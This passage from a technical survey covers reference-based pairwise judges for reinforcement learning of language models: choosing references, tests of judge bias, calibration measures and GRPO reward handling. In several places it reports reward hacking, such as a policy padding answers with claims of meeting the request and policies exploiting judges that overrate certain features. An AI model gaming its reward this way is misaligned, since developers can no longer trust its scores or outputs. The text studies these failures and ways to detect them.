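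The choice of instructions mattered too. Lei and colleagues preferred instructions on which the best available answer scored far above the starting model's own. This gave a WritingBench score of 86.98, compared with 86.29 for choosing the hardest instructions and 85.91 for using all of them. With an absolute score as the reward, the policy reached only 84.50, but the absolute scorer also saw no reference, so the difference can't be attributed to the type of score alone.

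The candidate always comes second in the judge's prompt. Lei and colleagues expect the judge to favor the first answer, so this order makes it harder for the policy to win, as a slightly better reference would. Using only one order also halves the number of judgements. But some judges favor the second answer, and with one of those the policy would win too easily and move on to stronger references too soon.

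### Another rollout as the reference

Jia and colleagues avoid outdated references by choosing a new one for every group of answers. Their policy, Writing-Zero, writes several answers to a request, and the training program picks one at random as the reference for the group. The reference improves as fast as the policy, so the chance of beating it stays near 0.5 throughout training. They had considered using the best answer from an earlier group, but found that the policy soon wrote better ones. Identifying the best answer would also have required another scoring model, because their judge only compares pairs.

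The randomly chosen reference sets the threshold that the other rollouts must beat. If it is the second-best answer, only the best rollout wins and all the rest get −1, however much they differ in quality.

Jia and colleagues therefore drop any group of 16 rollouts in which 13 or more get the same reward. If the judge ranks the rollouts perfectly and the reference gets −1 because it doesn't beat itself, the number of winners is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15. The filter drops 7 of these 16 cases, or 44% of groups. A less consistent judge would produce more balanced groups, so the filter would drop fewer, but more of the remaining verdicts would be wrong. Pivot scoring in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* also picks a random rollout, but it uses the judge's scores as rewards and so preserves more of the differences between rollouts.

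The main experiment started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model without instruction training. Jia and colleagues compared their method to GRPO with a scalar reward model. The in-house scores come from a model they trained on human preferences for their own test questions.

| Policy | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Scalar reward, GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 |

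The scalar-reward policy's high WritingBench score is misleading, because its answers began turning into gibberish early in training. The policy also padded its answers with explanations of how well they met the request, which made up about 22% of its text, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero. This happened even though the scalar reward model agreed with human preferences more often than the pairwise judge did (64.7% versus 57.5% on literary and workplace writing).

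The same method gave a smaller advantage when Jia and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions. In a human evaluation on 166 requests, the trained model's answers beat those of the scalar-reward version 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They beat the starting model's answers 47 times and lost 13 times. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the random reference, because the judge and the training algorithm changed as well.

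The average win rate stays near 0.5 by design, so it can't show whether such a policy is improving. Jia and colleagues needed their separate scoring model to see that Writing-Zero was getting better.

### The starting model as a safeguard

A reference that the policy can easily beat is still useful if its purpose is to prevent a decline. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to make fewer false claims in long answers. An automatic checker splits each answer into claims and looks for evidence on the web. With F correct claims out of T, the reward is

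$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[y \succ r].$$

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. The third adds μ if the judge prefers the candidate y to the starting model's answer r. The starting model also acts as the judge. It writes its own answer first and then compares the two.

Without the third term, the policy can raise its reward by adding facts that are true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. The table shows averages over six benchmarks, with GPT-4o judging the win rates.

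| Reward | Correct claims (share) | Correct claims (number) | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding the comparison to the accuracy reward lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points, a large effect for a term with a weight of only 0.1. In an answer with 20 claims, replacing a false claim with a true one raises the first term by 1/21, or about 0.048, so winning the comparison adds about as much reward as correcting two claims. The last row shows that a strong enough incentive for detail can outweigh the comparison.

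A fixed reference does little harm here even if every rollout beats it, which is the usual objection to using one. Each rollout then gets the same extra 0.1, which has no effect in GRPO because it compares rewards within a group. The comparison affects training again when some rollouts fall below the starting model's standard.

### A judge that learns to recognize the expert

Cai and colleagues keep an expert's answer as the reference throughout training and change the judge instead. They call their judge a critic, though it is unrelated to PPO's reward-predicting network. The critic compares the expert's answer with the policy's answer, without labels showing which is which, and picks one or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the policy receives 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer. One language model serves as both critic and policy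 and improves at both during training.

When the critic declares a tie, the critic and the policy each get a reward between 0 and 1. In the best setting for mathematics, the policy got 0.6 and the critic got 0.55, so the critic does best to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. A policy whose answers match the expert's then gets a steady 0.6. Without the tie option, its reward would be 0 or 1 at random, which has the maximum variance of 0.25 and gives the policy nothing to learn from.

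The critic has to keep training because the policy changes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that, in a similar method, a classifier fitted only to the initial policy can reward features that no longer distinguish the policy's answers from human ones. But a critic trained only on recent answers stops detecting old tricks, and Cai and colleagues saw their policy cycle through a fixed set of them. They therefore drew half of the critic's training examples from a store of all earlier answers.

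The method was compared with reinforcement learning that uses an automatic correctness check, and with several other methods that learn from expert answers. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24. The poetry figures measure how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Task and model size | Best alternative | Learned critic | Correctness check |
|---|---|---|---|
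| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | |

The learned critic provides much of the benefit of a correctness check without needing one, perhaps partly because it is shown both answers. When the critic was given only one answer and had to classify whether an expert had written it, a small model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.3% to 36.9%. Each figure has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

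However, training rewards the critic for identifying the expert's answer rather than for judging quality. A tie means the critic can't tell the answers apart. If the policy wrote a better answer than the expert's, a good critic could use the difference in quality to tell which was which, and the policy would lose. The method is therefore well suited to catching up with experts but not to surpassing them.

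### Wrong and incomplete references

Suppose the reference for the sum of 1 to 100 leaves out the last number and gives 4,950. Some rollouts give the correct answer, 5,050, and others make the same mistake as the reference. A judge that treats the reference as correct might give the correct rollouts a win probability of 0.1 and the mistaken ones 0.5, so training reinforces the mistake. A judge that detects the error might give the correct rollouts 0.9 and the mistaken ones 0.5, so training reinforces the correct answer. With these numbers, the judge has to detect the error more than half the time for correct rollouts to score higher on average.

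A wrong reference does the most damage when it contains a common mistake, because a judge that treats the reference as correct will favor rollouts that repeat the mistake. If no rollout repeats it, the judge gives all of them low scores, whether or not they are correct, and the policy learns little but isn't pushed toward a particular error. Checking references against the answers of strong models, as ByteDance's Seed team did, can catch some of these mistakes before training.

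A reference may also be correct but incomplete. If it consists only of the number 5,050, a rollout that shows its working may win for that alone, and nearly every rollout will get a high reward. The reference should therefore have the same form as the answers the developer wants. In open-ended tasks, a reference that omits a requirement lowers the standard. If the reference is a travel plan that ignores the request for a museum, it loses to a good rollout that includes one but ties with a rollout that makes the same omission.

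For many requests, the reference is only one of several good answers. A judge that compares quality can allow for this by rating a rhyming poem as equal to an equally good poem in free verse. But if the experts always write free verse, a critic that learns to tell their answers from the policy's can identify the policy's poems by their rhyme. In the poetry experiment by Cai and colleagues, the policy's and critic's rewards rose and fell repeatedly, and so did the policy's validation score, although it trended upward overall. They leave open whether this reflects several equally valid styles or harmful instability. Using several references, as discussed for Bradley–Terry models, makes the reward depend less on one writer's taste.

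### When style gives the reference away

If all the references come from the same source, a judge can learn to recognize them even if it never sees a label. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) warns that treating every expert solution as good and every policy solution as bad teaches a critic to tell styles apart instead of judging the quality of the reasoning.

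To fix this, they include policy solutions that reach the expert's final answer among the good examples, and expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors among the bad ones. The critic can then no longer succeed by recognizing who wrote a solution. Their critic scores one solution at a time, but the same idea would work for a judge that compares two, whose training pairs could set a correct policy solution against an incorrect one, or an expert's solution against a corrupted copy.

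This method beat ordinary training on the expert solutions in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset when it used the best of three ways of spacing the rewards. The largest models had 8 billion parameters. The comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the mixed examples contributed. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that checking the final answer can miss errors in the reasoning and penalize solutions that are partly right. If the expert's final answer is wrong, policy solutions that repeat it count as good examples.

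A judge that is prompted rather than trained doesn't learn who wrote the references, but it may still favor text that resembles its own. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, Qwen-Plus wrote some of the references and also judged the rollouts. Such a preference would make those references harder to beat and encourage the policy to copy Qwen-Plus's style. The trained model averaged 84.49 with Qwen-Plus as the judge and 84.30 with DeepSeek-V3, so the gains don't depend on Qwen-Plus judging its own answers. The check isn't fully independent, because another DeepSeek model had written some of the references. A developer who can choose freely should use unrelated models for the references and the judge.

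## Testing the judge before using it

A judge may favor the longer answer, the answer shown first or the one labeled as the reference, and a single win probability does not reveal such a bias. Developers can test for these biases before training by giving the judge pairs whose right verdict they already know. They can make most of these pairs by altering the reference, so only the last test in the table needs human labels.

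| Test | What a good judge does |
|---|---|
| Reference against itself | Gives 0.5 |
| Paraphrase against the reference | Gives about 0.5 |
| Each pair in both orders | Picks the same answer |
| Padded answer against the original | Gives 0.5 or slightly less |
| Reference with a planted error against the reference | Gives nearly 0 |
| Pairs labeled by people | Agrees with people and states accurate probabilities |

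### Copies and paraphrases

When a judge compares two identical answers, developers have to check the result before averaging the two orders, because the average is always 0.5 unless the prompt labels one copy as the reference. If the judge only names a winner, this test needs many questions. With 200 questions, an unbiased judge would rarely pick the first copy less than 43% or more than 57% of the time.

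Comparing the reference with a paraphrase of it is a harder test, because averaging the two orders no longer guarantees a score of 0.5. The paraphrase should include harmless differences that judges are known to mistake for errors. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected a correct answer because it listed several values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified. GPT-4o judged 96.9% of whole-number answers correctly, but only 87.1% of answers with several values. A judge may also prefer a paraphrase written by its own underlying model, so an unrelated model or a person should write the paraphrases.

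A judge that gives 0.5 to everything would pass both tests, so the set also needs pairs with an obvious winner. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built from German public law exams, has its judges score three controls for each case: the reference solution, the solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. When compared with the reference solution, the last two should each get a win probability near 0.

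### Order and padding

Swapping the order of the answers shows how much more often the first answer wins and how often the judge picks the same answer in both orders. Averaging the two orders corrects a steady preference for one position but does not help much if the verdicts are mostly noise. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-7B in four languages, using damaged copies of good reference answers. The measured position bias was below 0.10 in every language, but in Swahili the judge's consistency across the two orders was only 0.48, about what random choices would produce.

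For the padding test, the developer adds sentences that restate the question or repeat the conclusion, then compares the padded answer with the original. The developer can also pad a candidate that the judge has already compared with the reference, and should then measure the change in the margin rather than in the win probability. Adding 0.49 to the margin raises a win probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but raises one of 0.90 only to 0.94. A developer who padded only strong answers and looked at win probabilities could easily miss the bias.

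The size of the bias can depend on the language. In *BabelJudge*, redundant text misled the judge significantly more often in Hindi than in English, although the same procedure added the padding in both languages. The bias can also depend on the prompt. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), changing one word of the instructions made judges go from rejecting too many computer programs to accepting too many. Developers should therefore repeat the tests whenever they edit the prompt.

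### Planted errors

To plant an error, the developer copies the reference and changes one thing that matters, such as a date or the sign of a number in a calculation. The altered copy should almost always lose. The errors should resemble the policy's own, and the developer should count the judge's misses separately for each kind of error. Even a judge that catches all 30 planted errors of one kind may have a true miss rate of almost 10% for that kind.

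Researchers usually have a language model write the wrong answers used to test a judge, as *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) points out. The model may fail to introduce an error, or may change the style along with the facts, so a small edit that a person or program has checked is safer.

The developer should also plant errors in the reference and leave the candidate correct. A judge that compares the answers on their merits should then prefer the candidate. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) ran a similar test on judges that check tool calls, the commands with which a language model operates other software. When the reference named a wrong value, the judges accepted 15 to 57 percentage points fewer of the correct values and 20 to 58 points more of the wrong ones. (These figures come from the two benchmarks whose wrong values real models had produced.)

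*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found a different failure. Judges did not reliably follow a reference answer when researchers replaced the name in it with an incorrect one that contradicted the judges' training. The two results are compatible if judges rely on the reference for details they could not have learned in training, such as a value in a tool call, and on their training for familiar facts. A developer therefore has to test the judge with errors planted in the kind of material it will grade.

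### How much the judge depends on the reference

Another check is to have the judge grade single answers with and without the reference. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, did this in three languages. They first measured what each judge knew about the task, which they call calibration, though it does not involve probabilities. They then varied whether the prompt contained the reference answer and where it appeared. Without the reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding it reversed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, but this is the most extreme result and a poor guide to how a typical judge behaves. On a subset that people had also graded, the changes generally agreed with the human judgments.

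Other studies also found that a reference answer helps judges tell right answers from wrong ones. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) had judges grade 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. Two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters could not reliably distinguish right from wrong answers without the answer key. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect answers) was 0.919 with the reference and 0.645 with neither the reference nor the relevant source knowledge. Part of that gain was mechanical, because the correct answers in the test repeated the reference.

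According to *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026), a judge without a reference has to solve the question itself before it can grade the answer. The developer can check this by having the judge answer the test questions, then looking separately at its verdicts on the questions it got wrong.

A reference can also make a judge too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges with only the reference wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference was incomplete. Judges with a reference can be much less accurate on open-ended tasks. With a reference, a small judge in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) was 88.0% accurate on questions with one right answer, but only 28% accurate on a test of precise instruction following. Its accuracy on that test was 50% with a checklist.

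### Accuracy, Brier score and calibration error

A judge can pass the consistency tests and still give scores that don't match human ratings. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with human ratings. The last test therefore compares the judge's scores with human ratings, and Bavaresco (2025) recommends using human labels for the specific task.

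Suppose people have labeled n pairs. For pair i, let wᵢ be the win probability and let yᵢ be 1 if people preferred the candidate and 0 if they preferred the reference. *Accuracy* is the share of pairs for which wᵢ falls on the same side of 0.5 as yᵢ. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the two:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. A judge that is always right and completely certain scores 0, and one that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25.

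To find the *calibration error*, the developer sorts the pairs into bins by win probability, for example from 0.7 to 0.8. In each bin b, which holds n_b pairs, the average win probability should match the share of pairs that the candidate actually won. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

$$\text{Calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar w_b-\bar y_b\big|.$$

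For example, suppose two judges compare the same 100 pairs of answers. Each favors the candidate in 50 pairs and the reference in the other 50, and is right in 40 pairs of each group. They differ only in how confident they are.

| | Cautious judge | Confident judge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the favored answer | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.196 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.19 |

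The confident judge's Brier score is worse because each of its 20 mistakes has a squared error of 0.98, compared with 0.64 for each of the cautious judge's mistakes. An underconfident judge that gave its favored answer a probability of only 0.60 would do just as badly. Its Brier score and calibration error would both be 0.20.

A low calibration error does not make a judge useful. For example, if the candidate wins half of all pairs, a judge that always gives 0.5 has a calibration error of 0. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore reports calibration error but relies on the Brier score and a similar measure to compare judges on fixed data.

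Poor calibration is often easy to correct. *Platt scaling* replaces the judge's margin m with am + b before applying the sigmoid, and chooses a and b to make the human labels as probable as possible. In the example, it would turn the confident judge's 0.99 into 0.80. If a is positive, the ranking of the answers stays the same, so the correction can't fix a wrong ranking. In an unlabeled comparison averaged over both orders, b should be 0 so that two identical answers still get 0.5.

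Measuring calibration takes more labels than measuring accuracy. With 200 pairs, an accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way. If the same pairs fall evenly into ten bins, each bin holds only 20. Even if a judge is correct to give a probability of 0.7, the observed share of wins in that bin would typically differ from 0.7 by about 0.08 by chance. A small test should therefore use fewer bins. Disagreement between people limits the accuracy a judge can reach.

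A judge's accuracy also depends on the mix of pairs it is tested on. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes judges that recognized over 96% of correct outputs but under 25% of incorrect ones. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be about 89% accurate if nine outputs in ten were correct, but only about 60% accurate if half were. In a reference comparison, the developer should calculate accuracy separately for the pairs the candidate won and the pairs it lost.

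### When the right order is enough

As with scalar scores, choosing the best of several answers only requires the judge to rank them correctly, so the cautious and confident judges would be equally useful. Training with GRPO also depends mostly on the ranking, although the spacing of the rewards still matters.

Calibration matters when a developer uses the judge's win probabilities themselves, for example to estimate a win rate, to combine them with the 0-or-1 rewards of a correctness check, or to keep only answers above a fixed threshold. Suppose two judges both favor the candidate in all of 100 pairs, and people agree in 80 of them. A cautious judge whose probabilities average 0.80 matches the true win rate, while a confident judge whose probabilities average 0.99 overestimates it. Zhou, Resck and colleagues, in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, found that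 judges' scores for single answers varied systematically with the language, so a fixed threshold accepted very different shares of answers in different languages. The usual tests of pairwise accuracy do not detect this problem.

### VerifyBench and the choice of test cases

VerifyBench, by Yan and colleagues, is a test of methods for checking whether answers are correct. Its ordinary set has 1,000 questions from 41 sources, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. At least two people labeled each question's answers. The hard set has 1,000 answers, 709 of them wrong, on which five strong models had split three to two over correctness. The table shows the accuracy of several judges and, for comparison, of a rule that rejects every answer.

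| Judge | Ordinary set | Ordinary set, no reference | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% | 51.5% |
| Reject everything | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.9% |

On the hard set, Qwen3-32B barely outperforms a rule that never reads the answers. This is partly because Yan and colleagues chose the set using disagreements among five models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. At most three of the five were right about any answer when it was selected, so their average accuracy at that stage could not exceed 60%. They averaged 61% in the final test. The hard set is therefore a fairer test of other models, such as gpt-oss-120b.

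A developer could build a similar set by collecting pairs on which several judges disagree and having people label them. VerifyBench can't replace such a set for reference comparison, because it tests only whether judges recognize correct answers. A judge could score 95% on it and still fail to identify which of two correct answers explains the solution better.

### Probabilities that contradict one another

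Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tested eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters for preference cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The models compared summaries of news articles and replies in conversations, without a reference answer. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three.

Cycles were most common when the judges compared six replies for how engaging they were, with an average rate of 0.44. The maximum is 0.40 if every pair has exactly one winner, so the count probably includes pairs whose winner changed with the order of the replies. Position bias may therefore explain some of the cycles.

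The judges' choices of winner were often more reliable than their probabilities. Qian and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each judge's comparisons of summaries twice, once with the probabilities and once with only the winners. Using only the winners brought the ranking closer to people's for six of the eight judges. The two rankings would have been the same if the probabilities had fitted the Bradley–Terry model. For Qwen2.5-7B, discarding the probabilities raised the rank correlation with people from 42.4 to 44.6, on a scale where 100 means the same order.

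To combine several judges, Qian and colleagues give each judge k its own number τₖ (they write it σₖ and call the method BT-σ):

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\tau_k}\right).$$

All judges share the same scores s, and a noisier judge has a larger τ. If one answer leads by 1 point, a judge with τ = 0.5 gives it a win probability of 0.88, and a judge with τ = 2 gives it 0.62. The method estimates the scores and the τ values together from the comparisons, without human labels. Judges with fewer cycles generally received a smaller τ, so their verdicts had more influence.

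The correction raised the average rank correlation from 49.4 to 50.5 for summaries and from 58.5 to 59.8 for conversations, compared with the Bradley–Terry model that treats all judges alike. The correlation rose on six of the eight criteria and fell slightly on the other two. These gains are modest, and the correction needs several judges. With only one judge, multiplying τ and all the scores by the same number leaves every probability unchanged, so the data can't determine τ. The correction also can't show whether people prefer an answer 70% of the time when its predicted probability of winning is 0.7, and it can give too much weight to a judge that is consistently wrong.

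### Calibration during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a calibrated judge could replace the answer key in training. Their judge is given no reference answer and outputs the probability that the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They averaged that probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then applied Platt scaling fitted to 1,024 labeled answers, which lowered a raw probability of 0.80 to 0.71.

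They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps, changing only the reward, and measured its accuracy on the test set MATH500.

| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Probability of the verdict word | 75.5% |
| Specially trained judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The specially trained judge ended 1.30 points ahead of a judge that used the probability of the verdict word. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.50 to 3.10, so the true difference could be zero. The 1.30 points also don't measure the benefit of calibration, because both judges were calibrated by Platt scaling on the same labels and no run used an uncalibrated judge. The judges shared the same underlying model, prompt and averaging over orders, but differed in whether the model had been specially trained to give probabilities for a list of options. Each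 reward had only one training run, and Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the specially trained judge.

The difference between the judges was clearer in their probabilities. On the answers the policy wrote during training, the specially trained judge had a lower Brier score than the other judge (0.077 against 0.106) and a lower calibration error (0.074 against 0.141). Its better probabilities had a limited effect on the policy, partly because in 57% of the groups all eight rollouts were right or all eight were wrong, which left almost no training signal.

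Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the Platt scaling to problems of mixed difficulty, and the calibration did not hold on harder ones. When they trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. A developer should therefore calibrate the judge on labeled pairs that are as difficult as the training questions. About a hundred may be enough to help, since using 100 labels from programming tasks reduced the judge's calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

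### A fixed test and a changing policy

High accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't guarantee that a judge will work well in training. Echo-N1's scalar judge, for example, was accurate but still exploitable. The test answers come from models that weren't trained on this judge's scores, whereas training makes a policy more likely to write whatever the judge overrates. Suppose one ordinary answer in 1,000 has a feature that makes the judge overrate it. A test with 500 candidate answers has only a 39% chance of including such an answer, and a single mistake would hardly change the accuracy. A training batch of 4,096 rollouts would contain about four, and each would receive too high a reward.

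Accuracy is still informative when the differences between judges are large. Yan and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters using five different checkers, one a rule-based program and the others language models. The checkers that did well on VerifyBench produced larger improvements, and weak ones could make the model worse. But the accuracy of the language-model checkers ranged from 61% to 95%, so the experiment is little help in choosing between judges at 90% and 92%. Its mathematics problems also gave the model fewer ways to exploit a checker than open-ended writing would.

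Developers can detect exploitation if they keep testing the judge on the policy's latest answers. Throughout training, Agnihotri and Kapoor compared each reward with an answer key that they did not use as a reward. Their judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit it. For tasks without an answer key, people would have to label new samples at intervals. If the win probability rises but people's preference for the answers does not, developers have a reason to stop training.

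## Using the probability as a training reward

A developer can use the win probability directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. GRPO then rescales this reward within each group of answers to the same question, so an answer's effect on the policy depends on the other answers' win probabilities as well as its own.

### One training step

Suppose the policy generates four rollouts for one question. A scalar reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 8 and scores the reference 1. Subtracting the reference's score gives differences of −1, 0, 1 and 7, which the sigmoid converts into win probabilities of 0.269, 0.5, 0.731 and 0.999. A judge that compares each rollout with the reference would produce such probabilities without the scores.

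GRPO turns each reward r into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}.$$

The raw scores have a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 3.11, and the win probabilities have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.271. Normalizing the third rollout's reward gives (2 − 2.75)/3.11 = −0.24 with the raw scores and (0.731 − 0.625)/0.271 = +0.39 with the win probabilities. The last two columns of the table show a reward of 1 for beating the reference and 0 otherwise.

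| Rollout | Raw score | Advantage | Win probability | Advantage | Win or loss | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.88 | 0.269 | −1.31 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.56 | 0.500 | −0.46 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.24 | 0.731 | +0.39 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | 8 | +1.69 | 0.999 | +1.38 | 1 | +1 |

The third rollout beats the reference and is the second-best in the group, but training on raw scores would make it less likely because the fourth rollout's score of 8 pulls the mean above the third's score. If the fourth rollout had scored 3 instead, the third rollout's advantage would be +0.45 from raw scores and +0.59 from win probabilities. One extreme score can therefore change whether training makes another rollout more or less likely, and the sigmoid largely prevents this.

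The sigmoid protects much less against the extreme rollout itself. If the judge is wrong about the fourth rollout, training still reinforces the mistake, with an advantage of 1.38 instead of 1.69. GRPO already limits outliers, since no advantage in a group of four can exceed √3, or about 1.73, however high the score. This is probably another reason Preference as Reward helped less under GRPO than under PPO.

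GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every word in it. The optimizer tries to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big),$$

where G is the number of rollouts, |yᵢ| is the length of rollout i, and ρ is a word's new probability divided by its old one. (Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model.) Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set ε_low to 0.2 and ε_high to 0.3. If a word in the third rollout had a probability of 0.10, the optimizer gains nothing by raising it above 0.13. For a word in the first rollout, it gains nothing by going below 0.08. When the optimizer makes only one update per batch, ρ is still 1 and these limits have no effect,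 as *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) points out.

The factor 1/|yᵢ| divides a rollout's training signal evenly among its words. Each word in a below-average answer of 1,000 words is penalized half as much as each word in an equally poor answer of 500 words, so answers can grow longer even if the judge doesn't favor length.

### Win-or-lose rewards

Rounding the win probability to a win or a loss discards the judge's confidence. In the example, the third and fourth rollouts get the same advantage, and so do the first and second, although the second ties with the reference. Counting the tie as half a win would give the four rollouts advantages of −1.51, −0.30, +0.90 and +0.90.

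If a share p of the rollouts in a group win, each winner gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each loser gets −√(p/(1 − p)), as *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) shows. When one rollout in eight wins, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. When seven in eight win, they get +0.38 each and the loser gets −2.65. Early in training, when few rollouts beat a strong reference, the policy therefore learns mainly from those few winners, and a single undeserved win does a lot of harm. Later, when most rollouts win, it learns mainly from the few that lose.

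The average size of the advantages is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate. At a win rate of 95%, it is 44% of its maximum, while the variance of the reward is 19% of its maximum. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore keeps the policy learning for longer as its win rate against the reference rises.

Whether to round the probability to 0 or 1 depends on how informative the judge's confidence is. Rounding changes little if the judge reasons before its verdict, because its probabilities are then usually close to 0 or 1. Without that reasoning, the difference between 0.55 and 0.95 is informative, and rounding discards it. But a policy can raise a continuous reward from 0.85 to 0.95 by exploiting the judge, while a rounded reward would stay the same. Rounded rewards also take the same two values as a correctness check, though *Seed1.5-Thinking* successfully combined such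 checks with continuous probabilities.

### When every rollout beats the reference

Suppose four rollouts all beat the reference easily, with win probabilities of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. What the policy learns from them depends on the details of the algorithm.

| Treatment of the reward | Advantages |
|---|---|
| Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| Subtract the mean only | −0.01, 0, 0, +0.01 |
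| Round to win or lose | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Standard GRPO magnifies a reward difference of 0.01 into an advantage as large as any produced by win probabilities in the worked step. The variant Dr. GRPO subtracts only the mean, which leaves almost no signal, and rounding the rewards leaves none. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats how these algorithms handle the standard deviation as the essential difference between them. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), when a group contains only two reward values, the advantages in standard GRPO depend only on how many rollouts received each value, so rewards of 0.98 and 0.99 have the same effect as 0 and 1.

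Magnified advantages don't mean that the average reward rises quickly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from the company Reflection, describes the speed of improvement as

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R,$$

where R is the average reward, σ_R is the standard deviation within a group and κη is a constant of the training setup. The standard deviation is 0.271 in the worked step and 0.007 in the group that always wins. By this formula, the win probability rises about 38 times more slowly in the second case, although the pushes on the policy are equally strong.

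Those pushes are useful if the rollout at 0.99 really is the best one, but harmful if the differences are noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) separates each reward into true quality and noise and shows that the division magnifies both. Suppose the noise in the win probability has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the true win probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 0.20, noise makes up 0.25% of the variance. If their standard deviation is only 0.005, noise makes up 80%, and the policy mostly learns random preferences.

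A high win probability doesn't always make noise dominate the reward. If the noise is in the judge's margin, the sigmoid compresses the noise and the real differences by about the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation scales both back up. Noise does dominate when the rollouts are almost equally good. It also dominates when the reward is the share of wins over repeated judgements, because the random variation in that share shrinks more slowly than the real differences as the win probability rises.

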